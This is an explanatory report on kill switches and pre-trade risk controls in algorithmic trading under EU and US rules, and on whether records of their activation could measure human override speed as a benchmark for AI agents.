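# Kill switches in algorithmic trading and what their activation records could measure

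## Automated trading and the controls that stop it

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other financial instruments by computer programs that decide at least some details of each order, such as whether to send it, when, at what price, in what quantity, and what to do with it afterwards. Some programs decide what to buy. Others carry out a person's decision in small pieces, so that a large purchase does not push up the price. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to firms and national regulators, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. If a program chose the price or the timing, ESMA counts the trade as algorithmic even if a trader had to approve it first.

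A trading program can send wrong orders faster than anyone can read them. In the best-known case, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Regulators in Europe and the United States require firms to have controls against such failures. The most drastic of these controls is the kill switch, called "kill functionality" in European rules, which can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders in an emergency.

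When a control fires, it can leave a time-stamped record of what triggered it and what it stopped. Such records might show how much practical control people keep over automated systems. If so, they might also provide a reference figure for AI agents (programs built on AI models) that buy, pay or trade on someone's behalf. Judging whether the records can do this requires knowing what the controls do, which is easiest to see by following one order.

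### The path of an order

Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares and its trading firm uses an execution algorithm to buy them. The algorithm splits this "parent order" into a few hundred "child orders" and sends them out over the day. Each child order passes through the firm's gateway, the software that connects the firm to the market. It then reaches a trading venue, an exchange or similar platform where buyers' and sellers' orders meet. If a seller's price is low enough, the order trades. Otherwise it rests in the order book, the venue's list of open orders, until someone trades against it or the firm withdraws it.

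The earliest place to stop the order is inside the firm, with a pre-trade control, which is an automatic check that an order must pass before it reaches the venue. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets the standards for firms, lists the basic kinds: limits on an order's price, value and size, a cap on the number of messages, and a throttle that switches a strategy off after it has repeated itself a preset number of times. A typing error that adds a zero to the quantity trips the size limit. A program stuck in a loop may send orders that each look ordinary, and only a count or a running total will catch it, which is why ESMA expects firms to check the parent order and the sum of the child orders as well as each child order.

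ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot lift it alone. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold that the trader may dismiss, preferably by a deliberate step such as retyping the order's details.

Similar checks apply later in an order's path. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends that traders, brokers and exchanges each set a maximum order size. The trader's limit reflects its own appetite for risk, the broker sets a limit for each customer, and the exchange's limit depends on how much the market in that product can absorb. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2023), the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) expected its full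 set of optional checks to add well under a microsecond of delay. NYSE passes every order through these checks, even if the firm has set no limits, so that no firm gains speed by opting out.

Once an algorithm is sending orders, European rules require both the trader in charge of it and a risk function that does not answer to that trader to monitor them in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. This monitoring can detect patterns across orders that checks on single orders would miss. According to ESMA, an alert may lead the firm to stop an algorithm in one instrument or for one client, stop it altogether, cancel orders, leave the market or use the kill functionality.

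A firm's own kill functionality can cancel orders that have passed every check and are resting in the order book. FIA advises firms to make it precise enough to target a single trading system, and to let both the trader and the person responsible for risk operate it. FIA also calls it a last resort, for use when other measures have failed or are not feasible, and suggests that good pre-trade controls at every level may make it redundant. If so, a careful firm might go for years without using it.

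Venues have their own kill functionality, which matters most when a firm's systems have frozen and it cannot cancel its orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the companion standard for venues, lists three occasions for using it: when a member asks because it is technically unable to delete its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders, and when the venue or a regulator has suspended the member.

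CME Group's *Kill Switch*, a documentation page from the Chicago futures exchange operator, describes a tool that blocks new orders in less than a second but can take longer to cancel existing ones. The tool does not cancel mass quotes, the bundles of buy and sell prices that market makers post. It also does not cancel resting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. According to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, a kill can cover a single connection, a whole trading firm, or a clearing firm (which stands behind other firms' trades) together with everyone who clears through it.

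Cutting a firm's connection is no substitute for a kill switch. According to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*, orders that a firm has already entered stay active after the exchange closes the firm's port, unless the firm has signed up for "cancel-on-disconnect", a service that withdraws orders when a connection drops. FIA wants that service to stay optional because losing their orders during an outage would increase the risk for some firms.

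The last control is a trading halt, which stops everyone from trading. FIA describes pauses of a few seconds and longer ones of a few minutes, known as circuit breakers, both triggered by large price moves. In US shares, a system called "limit up-limit down", which the SEC Historical Society dates to 2013 and 2014, sets price bands across the market and halts trading outside them. Because large price moves trigger these halts, a faulty algorithm that loses money steadily without moving prices far will not set one off.

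### What a stop leaves behind

Cancelling an order removes only the part that has not yet traded. Suppose the algorithm from the example falls into a loop, and by the time someone notices, it has bought 400,000 shares and has orders for another 20,000 in the book. The kill switch cancels the orders for 20,000, but the firm still owns 400,000 shares, 300,000 more than it intended to buy. Until it sells the surplus, it gains or loses money on those shares whenever the price moves, and selling them quickly may push the price down. European rules therefore require firms to plan separately for shutting down an algorithm and for managing the positions that remain.

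Undoing the trades is seldom an option. FIA says exchanges should aim to let all trades stand. Exchanges can usually intervene within a set time if a price was clearly erroneous, but FIA prefers that they adjust the price rather than cancel the trade, because the other party may already have acted on the position it thought it had. The European Commission's standard also requires venues to be able to cancel transactions after a malfunction, but this refers to malfunctions in the venue's own systems.

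Kill switches also differ in whether they cancel open orders, block new ones, or do both. The European definition covers only cancellation, so an algorithm that is still running could send new orders a moment later unless someone also shut it down or blocked it. Under FIA's definition, a kill switch typically cancels open orders and blocks new ones. On the futures exchange described in Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, the switch rejects all new orders, and cancelling open ones is optional.

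A complete block also stops orders that would reduce risk. During a CME kill, the affected customers can send only the messages that keep the connection alive, so a firm that has just stopped a runaway algorithm cannot use the same route to sell what the algorithm bought. FIA allows for switches that still let risk-reducing orders through.

### Automatic stops, overrides and releases

A record that a control was activated does not necessarily show that a person intervened. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) describes an NYSE rule on risk controls that distinguishes automatic actions from those a person requests. A firm may set a ceiling on the dollar value of everything it buys, sells or has on order in a day, and it chooses in advance what happens on a breach: a notification only, a block on new orders, or a block together with the cancellation of open orders other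 than those reserved for an auction. If the firm breaches the ceiling, the exchange carries out that choice without further instruction, which NYSE calls an "Automated Breach Action". A "Kill Switch Action" can have the same effect on the orders, but the exchange takes it only when the firm or its designated clearing firm expressly directs it to.

An override happens when a person stops or reverses what an automated system is doing. Of NYSE's two kinds of action, only the kill switch is an override. The automatic action depends on a limit that a person chose, perhaps months earlier, but nobody judges the situation when it arises.

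People can also decide to send an order that a control had stopped, which is a release. European rules permit firms to release a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it, and venues have a comparable procedure for orders above their own limits. A count of "human interventions" that included both releases and overrides would combine decisions to let trades through with decisions to stop them. The two are easy to confuse because ESMA writes of a trader "overriding" a block, which is a release in the sense used here.

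Some restarts are hard to classify. After a repetition throttle automatically disables a strategy, a designated member of staff must switch it back on, though this does not necessarily send out any blocked orders. NYSE likewise restores a blocked firm's access only with the consent of that firm and, if the firm has arranged it, of its clearing firm. These restarts resemble releases more than overrides, because a person has decided that trading may continue.

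The settings a firm chose beforehand can also determine which kind of event is recorded. Two firms might hit the same ceiling because of the same fault. If one had chosen to block and cancel, the exchange stops it at once and the event is recorded as an automatic stop. If the other had chosen notification only, a trader there reads the message, looks at the orders and directs the exchange to kill them, and the event is recorded as an override. A high number of overrides is therefore not a sign of good control, because the second firm's human control is more visible but its stop is very probably slower.

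An override can come from outside the firm whose algorithm is at fault. At CME, the clearing firm's risk staff can stop a trading firm, and so can the exchange, whose administrators can act in either firm's role. A useful record would have to show who activated the kill switch and whose orders were cancelled.

### What a benchmark needs

Such records could be used to measure override latency and the activation rate. Override latency is the time from the start of a fault until a person's intervention takes effect. An activation is any occasion on which a person or a preset limit triggers a control. The activation rate is the number of activations divided by a measure of exposure, such as firm-days or orders sent.

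Trading is a reasonable place to look for figures that might apply to AI agents, because the industry already has named controls, precise clocks and legal duties to intervene. ESMA notes that some trading firms also use AI, including reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI, to produce signals that conventional algorithms then act on, often with no person in between. FIA intends its recommended practices to cover AI as well as older technology.

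Either quantity could serve as a benchmark for other systems only if everyone counted the same thing. At present, an "activation of a kill switch" may cancel every open order at one venue and none at another. A fixed definition would also have to specify whether automatic stops count.

The records must also be comparable between firms. ESMA complains that firms divide up their activity in incompatible ways, with some treating many instruments and venues as a single strategy while others claim to run thousands of strategies. A rate of activations per strategy would therefore depend more on how a firm counts its strategies than on how well it controls its trading systems.

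Calculating a rate also requires a known population, including the firms and days with no incidents. Famous failures are of little help because they became public by going badly, and an accident that someone stopped after four seconds does not make the news.

Finally, someone outside the firm has to be able to see the data. Some of it exists. ESMA expects firms to count how many times their pre-trade controls trigger over a set period, but the counts are meant to help firms evaluate and revise their own limits. CME Group's *Risk Management Tools* describes an interface that generates reports of blocked, unblocked and cancelled orders, but access requires authorisation from a clearing firm or clearing administrator.

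## What European rules require

European law on algorithmic trading is based on the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), adopted in 2014. Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems and effective risk controls. The European Commission set out the detailed requirements in two regulatory technical standards (RTS), which it adopted in July 2016 from ESMA's drafts. RTS 6 (Regulation 2017/589) covers trading firms, and RTS 7 (Regulation 2017/584) covers trading venues.

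ESMA's guidance on these rules is not binding. In February, ESMA (2026) announced its briefing on algorithmic trading as a tool for aligning national regulators' practice. A firm that departs from the briefing need not explain why. The guidance still matters to firms because ESMA wrote it for the regulators who decide whether a firm has complied with RTS 6, and encourages them to use it in inspections.

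### Cancelling every open order

Article 12 of RTS 6, the kill-switch rule, requires a firm to be able to cancel its orders at every venue to which it connects, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order it has sent to a venue.

The power to cancel would be hard to use without that identification. Suppose a broker runs twelve algorithms and one starts to malfunction. If the broker can tell which orders came from that algorithm, it can cancel those and leave the rest in the book. Otherwise its only option is to cancel everything, including orders its clients still want, and whoever has to decide will probably hesitate.

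Article 12 requires only that firms have this capability. It does not specify when a firm must use it or who makes that decision. Other articles require that compliance staff always have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does. They also require a firm's testing methods to ensure that the firm can switch off an algorithm if stressed markets make that necessary.

Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer to a question about Article 12, a firm need not join all its systems so that a single button cancels every order in every asset class, for itself and its clients. ESMA accepts a mixture of switches and procedures that suits the firm's systems. A firm with one unified system could put a button at the highest level, with gradual procedures to limit the risk of market disorder. ESMA's condition is that a single decision by the firm should be able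 to trigger the immediate withdrawal of all its orders, or of any subset.

This flexibility makes activations harder to count. A firm with four trading systems may have four switches, so one decision to stop produces four sets of cancellations, perhaps several seconds apart. An observer could count this as one activation or four. Anyone measuring speed would also have to choose whether to use the time of the decision, the first switch or the last cancellation.

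More than one firm may be able to stop the same algorithm. Some firms give clients direct electronic access, which lets them send orders to a venue under the firm's trading code. The firm must apply its own pre-trade controls and monitoring to those orders, separate from any the client uses, and must be able to stop the client's orders altogether. If a firm uses an algorithm from an outside supplier, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent.

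### Limits on what an algorithm may send

Article 15 requires the basic pre-trade controls, which are the limits on price, value, size and messages, and the repetition throttle. The price limits, called price collars in the regulation, apply to each order and over a period of time. The message limit covers new orders, changes and cancellations.

The firm must count every order towards the limits as soon as the order is sent. It must also set overall limits on market and credit risk, based on factors such as its capital, strategy and experience. Its systems must automatically block orders that would breach its own risk thresholds, and orders from a trader who lacks permission to trade the instrument. Cancellations count as messages, so a firm that tried to withdraw thousands of orders one at a time could reach its own message limit. It has to design its kill functionality to allow for this.

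RTS 6 sets no figure for any of these limits. ESMA expects each firm to document its method for setting them and to base that method on quantitative data, considering the type of algorithm, the instruments and venues, market conditions and the firm's risk tolerance. It also expects trading, risk and compliance staff to take part. A firm may omit a control that does not fit its business, or whose purpose another control already serves, if it justifies the omission in its annual self-assessment. Two firms can therefore comply with the rules and block very different numbers of orders.

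After a flash crash (a sudden, steep fall in prices) in the Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and the national regulators jointly reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but that practices varied and were not always robust. The 2026 briefing gives no figures for how many firms fell short. It mainly sets out more precise expectations, including for hard and soft blocks.

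Under the briefing, hard blocks are mandatory for firms that trade by algorithm, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks. Traders should not bypass a hard block by changing its settings or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Where possible, firms should write the limits into the algorithm itself. A firm may let individual traders choose the thresholds for soft blocks if it trains them to do so. A run of soft blocks should alert the staff who monitor trading, since it may be the first sign of something unusual.

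For example, a firm might set a soft block at 50,000 shares and a hard block at 100,000. A trader who enters an order for 60,000 gets a warning, retypes the details and sends the order. The hard block stops an order for 120,000, and the trader may not send it as two orders of 60,000. The firm can release the blocked order through the procedure in Article 15(6), which involves the risk function and a designated person. The firm could also raise the limit, but ESMA expects a thorough review first, with risk and compliance staff involved.

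In the example, dismissing a warning, releasing one order and changing a limit are three different human decisions, and all of them let trading go ahead. After the limit has changed, later orders of the same size no longer trigger the block, so a fall in the number of blocked orders may mean only that the firm has loosened its limits.

### Two monitors and a five-second alert

Article 16 requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor trading for as long as the firm is sending orders to venues. The independent monitor may work for an outside company but must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA says that the head of a trading desk would not qualify, because they are not independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department would not qualify either, because it lacks the powers and procedures to challenge them.

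A firm's monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds after the "relevant event". They must also raise an alert if the firm's algorithm sets off a venue's circuit breaker. RTS 6 sets no comparable time limit for the human response. Monitoring staff must respond to problems "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary.

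The five-second rule covers little of the total delay, as a hypothetical timeline shows. At 10:00:00 an algorithm begins buying shares it should not buy, in orders small enough to pass every check. At 10:04:00 its total position crosses a limit, which is the first event the monitoring system can detect. The system must raise the alert by 10:04:05. The trader reads it, looks at the orders, calls the risk team and decides at 10:07:00 to use the kill functionality, which finishes cancelling the orders at 10:07:02. The override latency is seven minutes and two seconds. The firm complied with the five-second rule throughout, but the rule applied to only five seconds of that delay.

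Another set of controls affects the first four minutes. Article 17 of RTS 6 requires firms to assess their market and credit risk continuously after trades take place. A firm must be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time. It must also reconcile its own trading logs with information from venues, brokers and clearing houses, in real time if they supply the information that fast. For derivatives, it must also set position limits. In the example, a tighter position limit would have triggered the alert earlier, perhaps by minutes. When such a control fires, the firm must take "appropriate action", which may include shutting the algorithm down, but again there is no deadline.

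The lack of a deadline for people appears deliberate. Under the introductory text of RTS 6, alerts should come as close to instantly as technology allows, while the action that follows should be as fast as possible given a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. Another reason to leave out a deadline is that a hasty stop can do harm. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and a person rushing to meet a 30-second limit might cancel healthy orders in a falling market.

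However, words like "timely" are hard to test. A regulator can judge after an incident whether a firm's response was timely, but a firm cannot report what share of its responses were timely unless somebody defines the word. A fixed limit, even a generous one, would have given firms a reason to measure their response times in the same way.

One likely cause of delay is that the right people cannot reach each other, and the rules do address this. National regulators, venues and clearing firms must be able to contact a firm's monitoring staff at all times. The firm must periodically test its communication channels, including those used outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

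### Annual tests and a policy for using the switch

Every firm must assess its compliance once a year and produce a validation report. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit (if the firm has one) checks it, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants the self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article.

As part of this exercise, Article 10 requires the firm to stress test its trading systems and the procedures and controls in Articles 12 to 18, including the kill functionality in Article 12. The firm runs the tests away from its live systems, using twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it reached in the previous six months. ESMA acknowledges that the volume test is harder, since it has to cover everything from generating an order to processing the completed trade, and asks for a reasonable level of assurance.

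Article 10 does not require the firm to time its kill functionality under this load, and it sets no pass mark. A firm could easily record the time, though, and would then know how much of any future delay was due to its machines. The test would not measure how long a person takes to decide.

Article 14 requires a firm's business continuity arrangements to include a usage policy for the kill functionality and plans for shutdowns and remaining positions. The arrangements must also cover what to do if staff, systems or data centres are unavailable. The firm must train its staff in these arrangements and must review and test them every year.

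RTS 6 does not prescribe the content of the usage policy. One firm's policy might require staff to cancel all orders at the first unexplained position, while another's might follow FIA's advice and keep the switch as a last resort, after attempts to stop the single algorithm have failed. The same fault would then lead to a recorded activation at the first firm but might not at the second.

The table below sets out where RTS 6 gives firms a number and where it leaves the matter to their judgement.

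| Duty | What RTS 6 sets |
|---|---|
| Real-time alert | Within five seconds of the relevant event |
| Staff response to a problem | "In a timely manner" |
| Remedial action after an alert | "As soon as possible" |
| Cancelling orders with the kill functionality | "Immediately" |
| Limits on price, value, volume and messages | The firm chooses |
| Number of repetitions before a strategy is disabled | The firm chooses in advance |
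| Load in the annual stress test | Twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months |
| Test of business continuity arrangements | Once a year |
| Time to cancel all orders in a test | Nothing |

### What trading venues must be able to do

Under Article 18 of RTS 7, the European Commission also requires each trading venue to limit how many orders a member may send per second, to have mechanisms for managing volatility and to run its own pre-trade controls. A venue must be able to suspend a member's or a trader's access on its own initiative or at the request of the member, a clearing member, the national regulator or the clearing house, if its rules allow.

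Article 18 also sets out the three occasions for using a venue's own kill functionality: a request from a member that cannot delete its orders, erroneous duplicate orders, and a suspension. A client with direct access to the venue under a member's sponsorship can make the same request.

None of these occasions directly covers an algorithm that sends bad orders from a firm whose systems work normally. In that case the firm can still delete its orders, and the orders need not be duplicates. If the firm does not act, the venue's option under Article 18 is to suspend the firm and then cancel its orders. A venue's total number of kills would therefore combine frozen connections, duplicated orders and suspensions. Only some of these would involve a faulty algorithm, and a suspension could result from a different problem.

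RTS 7 also makes the venue responsible for ensuring that members have their own controls. The venue's conditions for access must include a policy on the use of the kill functionality, and its published policies must cover members' obligation to operate their own. Once a year, the venue must carry out a risk-based assessment of whether members meet its conditions. Sanctions for those that do not must include suspension and loss of membership.

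The numerical limits for venues resemble those for firms. A venue must generate real-time alerts within five seconds, and its monitoring of pre-trade controls may lag by no more than five seconds. Its systems must handle at least twice the highest number of messages per second recorded in the previous five years. Venues must deal with problems in their own systems "as soon as reasonably possible". Article 18 sets no deadline for a venue to carry out a member's request to cancel orders.

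### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have amended RTS 6 in 2025 or 2026. ESMA's February 2026 briefing is still based on the existing articles. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, and the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists Article 12's kill switch among that version's key provisions. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), supplements the regulation with conduct rules in its handbook.

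In April 2025 ESMA proposed replacing RTS 7 entirely, mainly to add rules on circuit breakers and remove overlaps with the EU's newer law on digital resilience in finance. The draft moves the provision on the venue's kill functionality from Article 18 to Article 16 and leaves the three circumstances unchanged. According to Markets Media's *ESMA Delivers Rules on Single Volume Cap, SIs, Circuit Breakers*, the Commission then had three months to decide whether to endorse ESMA's drafts.

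The new RTS 7 is probably still pending. In September 2026 the EU's legal database still marked the existing version as in force. Other parts of ESMA's package have moved ahead. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026) reported on 1 June that rules on trading-volume caps had been published in the EU's Official Journal. The new RTS 7 is not on the list of postponed MiFID II measures in Mayer Brown's *Reducing the Regulatory Burden* (2025), although that list includes a review of the standard on order record-keeping.

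ESMA's decision not to make venues publish information on circuit-breaker triggers bears on whether figures for kill-switch use could ever become public. Its draft would have required venues to publish information at least once a year on how their circuit breakers had been triggered. Several respondents to the consultation objected that detailed figures could mislead the public, erode confidence in the market or help manipulators. Some suggested giving the statistics only to national regulators. ESMA dropped the requirement and added an optional field to the template for reports to regulators, in which venues can describe the main events of the previous year but are not asked for a count.

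Circuit breakers halt trading for everyone, so market participants already see each halt as it happens. A kill-switch activation can reveal that a particular firm lost control of its trading, so the firms and venues concerned would have stronger reasons to keep it private. A proposal to publish kill-switch figures would probably meet at least as much resistance as one about circuit breakers.

### The FCA's review of ten trading firms

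The most direct recent account of how firms apply RTS 6 is the UK FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025. It covered ten principal trading firms of different sizes. Such firms trade with their own money, and the FCA regards them as a major source of liquidity. The FCA first reviewed each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to see whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6 and what evidence supported its conclusions. It then requested data and held meetings to examine particular areas more closely.

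The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms, in most cases adjusted to the type of algorithm and asset class. Many firms ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's gateway. When introducing an algorithm, firms also sent small pilot trades first and studied the results.

The weaknesses lay more in testing, documentation and responsibility. Some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for their controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. A few inventories of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one, which could delay the response in an emergency if nobody knows whom to call. Some firms' simulation tests were unsophisticated or covered too narrow a range of market conditions. Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, but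 some left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and compliance training.

At some firms, a small number of people had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse, which put their resources under significant pressure. These investigations take place after the trading, so the finding does not measure real-time response. It is still relevant to human control because it shows that a firm can have a working alert system but too few people to handle the alerts.

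The review does not mention kill functionality. It does not report whether the ten firms had tested theirs, how often they had used it or how long their staff took to respond to an alert. The FCA published only high-level observations and gave each firm detailed feedback privately, so it may have asked about these matters without publishing the answers. It had access to the firms' self-assessments, which should cover Article 12, and could have requested activation counts from all ten firms, but RTS 6 had not required them to define or count activations in the same way.

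## What United States rules require

The SEC regulates trading in shares and in options on them, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Neither the SEC's main rule on market access nor the CFTC's current rules on electronic trading risk mention kill switches. The SEC requires brokers to stop bad orders before they reach the market, and several exchanges offer kill switches as an extra. The CFTC proposed in 2015 to require kill switches for many futures traders but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

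### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private platform that matches orders), including those that let customers trade under the broker's identifier. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these firms to have documented controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access.

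Under the US rule, a firm's duties depend on its connection to the market, whereas RTS 6 applies to firms because they trade by algorithm. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which contains staff answers that do not bind the Commission, explains that the rule covers orders a person types as well as those a program generates. Manual checks are enough only if no electronic system is involved before the trade, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone and trades it in person. The rule does not apply to a broker that reaches exchanges only through another broker; the other broker must run the checks.

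The main financial control is a ceiling on total exposure, called a credit threshold for a customer and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading. The broker must reject any order that would exceed it. Suppose a customer has a limit of $5 million and has used $1 million when its program gets stuck in a loop and sends two $20,000 orders every second. Each order looks normal on its own, but after 100 seconds they have used the remaining $4 million, and the broker's system rejects every order that follows, even if nobody has noticed the fault.

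How long an automatic stop takes therefore depends on how much of the limit is left and how fast the program uses it up. With a limit of $3 million, the same loop would have run for 50 seconds. The rule does not specify a dollar amount for the limit. According to SEC staff, a broker should be ready to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. A broker connected to several exchanges may divide the limit among them, provided the parts add up to the total.

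Brokers must also reject erroneous orders, meaning those that fall outside appropriate price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. They can apply the limits to each order or over a short period.

The rule also requires compliance controls. Brokers must block orders that fail any legal requirement that applies before entry, and orders in securities that the customer may not trade. They must restrict their trading systems to authorised people and give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. This reporting requirement is the closest thing in the rule to a requirement for live monitoring, but the rule sets no deadline for acting on the reports.

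### Why fast cancellation is not enough

The rule requires a broker to stop a bad order before sending it. Under a method called "chase and cancel", the broker sends a doubtful order and cancels it a moment later. SEC staff say this does not satisfy the rule, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives. They also reject controls that scramble a bad order so that the exchange cannot process it, because malformed messages could cause the exchange operational problems.

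A kill switch therefore cannot replace these checks. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention kill switches or expressly require a broker to be able to cancel its resting orders. A broker could get part of a kill switch's effect by cutting a customer's limit to zero, which would block new orders but leave existing ones in the book. A broker with no way to cancel orders in an emergency would probably struggle to show that its controls met the rule's general standard of being reasonably designed. In Europe, Article 12 of RTS 6 expressly requires firms to be able to cancel their orders in an emergency.

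| | RTS 6 (Europe) | Rule 15c3-5 (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers and dealers with market access |
| Blocking bad orders before entry | Required | Required |
| Ability to cancel all open orders at once | Required | Not mentioned |
| Real-time information for staff | Alerts within five seconds | Immediate reports of completed trades |
| After a block | The firm may release a specific trade once the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it | The broker may change the threshold and should document why |
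| Annual check | Validation report, which senior management approves | Review, which the chief executive certifies |

### Who may change a limit

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its financial and compliance controls. SEC staff take this to mean that the broker can monitor the controls directly and that only the broker can adjust them in real time. A customer cannot hold that power, because a customer that has just hit its limit has an interest in raising it. A sister company that trades through the broker cannot hold it either.

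A narrow exception lets a broker hand specific compliance controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker, if that customer is better placed to apply them because it knows the final client. The first broker must do this by written contract, after a thorough review. It remains responsible, and it can never hand over the financial limits. It may use software from an outside supplier, including an exchange, but only if the supplier is independent of the customer. SEC staff expect the broker to check that independence itself.

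After a threshold blocks orders, the broker may decide that it was too low and raise it, following its supervisory procedures and recording its reasons. Unlike a European release, a raised threshold applies to every later order, so one recorded decision in the United States might cover a single order or several thousand. A comparison of how often people let blocked trading continue would have to count orders as well as decisions.

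At least once a year, the broker must review its market-access business to check that the controls work. The chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This gives a senior person a reason to ask whether the controls work, which may matter more than the certification itself. The rule does not prescribe a stress test like the one in RTS 6 or require anyone to time how long a stop takes.

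### Kill switches at the exchanges

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 led the SEC to charge the firm with violating the Market Access Rule. After the failure, the industry also looked for ways to stop a firm's trading from outside the firm. Markets Media reported on a year-long effort to agree on a common kill switch for the equities markets. The switches that exchanges describe in their rule filings still differ in who can trigger them, what they cancel and how a firm resumes trading.

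A filing in the Federal Register (2019) describes the kill switch procedure at one options exchange in the Nasdaq group. A member (a firm that trades on the exchange) triggers the switch by sending a request to the exchange's system. The system cancels all of the member's orders, blocks new ones, and sends an automated message once it has processed the request. To resume trading, the member must ask the exchange verbally. Exchange staff then change a setting to let the member back in, and the system notifies the member. The exchange also notifies the member's clearing firm. A parallel Federal Register notice presents the rule change as a fuller description of a switch already in use.

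A member can therefore stop trading quickly but must talk to exchange staff to restart, which prevents a faulty program from reconnecting by itself a second later. Because the member stays out of the market until exchange staff act, a trader who suspects a small fault might well try something less drastic first. An activation of this switch is an override, unless the member has programmed its own systems to send the request.

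Other tools activate without any such decision. The Federal Register (2014) describes one at an options exchange in the NYSE group, a "Risk Limitation Mechanism" that activates when a dealer breaches preset thresholds in one class of options. The exchange then cancels the dealer's resting quotes, some of its orders, or both, and rejects later ones until the dealer asks to resume. Options dealers often quote prices in many related contracts at once, and a sudden price move can fill many of those quotes before anyone reacts. The mechanism might therefore activate on a busy day when nobody's software is at fault, so adding its activations to those of the manual switch would make faults look more common than they are.

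NYSE's stock market offers both automatic action when a limit is breached and a kill switch that the firm directs. A clearing firm may also operate these controls, but only if the trading firm has consented (FinanceFeeds, *NYSE proposes pre-trade risk controls for entering and clearing firms*). Preset limits have become more alike across stock markets. When an NYSE-group exchange added to its limits in 2023, it modelled each new control on settings already available at Cboe, Nasdaq, MEMX and MIAX Pearl (Federal Register, 2023).

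An exchange's kill switch affects only the orders on that exchange, so a firm with orders on ten exchanges might have to send ten requests. SEC staff note a similar problem with preset limits, which a broker must coordinate if it relies on separate systems at several exchanges. Rule 15c3-5 has no equivalent to ESMA's condition that one decision should be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders.

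### A futures proposal that would have required kill switches

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which would have put risk controls on certain algorithmic trading firms, their brokers and the futures exchanges. The trading firms would have needed to be able to disengage their algorithms immediately, cancel some or all of their resting orders, and prevent new ones. This went further than the European definition of kill functionality, which covers only cancellation.

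The proposal did not specify when a firm should use the switch. FIA and the trading firm Gelber had suggested that kill switches have both automatic and manual triggers. KCG, another trading firm, wanted a firm's systems to send only risk-reducing orders once total risk passed a threshold, and supervisors to be able to stop all trading. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago thought a person should decide, after considering conditions at the firm and in the market. The CFTC left the choice to each firm. It also declined to require that switches let risk-reducing orders through, because it thought this might add too much complexity or be technically infeasible.

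Under the proposal, trading firms would also have sent the exchanges annual compliance reports that included the numerical settings of their controls. The exchanges could then have compared firms and identified those whose limits looked too loose. The settings alone would not have shown how often a control fired, but they would have helped an exchange interpret a low number of blocked orders.

The proposal met heavy opposition. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the first version drew 54 comment letters, and a further comment round in 2016 brought 19 more, all of which expressed concern. Later that year the CFTC reduced the three levels of controls to two, but this did not satisfy the critics, who objected to registering firms that held no customer money, to giving the regulator source code without a subpoena, and to detailed lists of required controls.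 Only the last objection was relevant to kill switches. In June 2020, the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the whole proposal.

### The Electronic Trading Risk Principles

The CFTC's replacement, *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), took effect in January 2021 and places duties on exchanges. An exchange must have rules for its participants that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. It must put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls. It must also promptly notify CFTC staff of any significant disruption on its platform, with information on the causes and the remedy.

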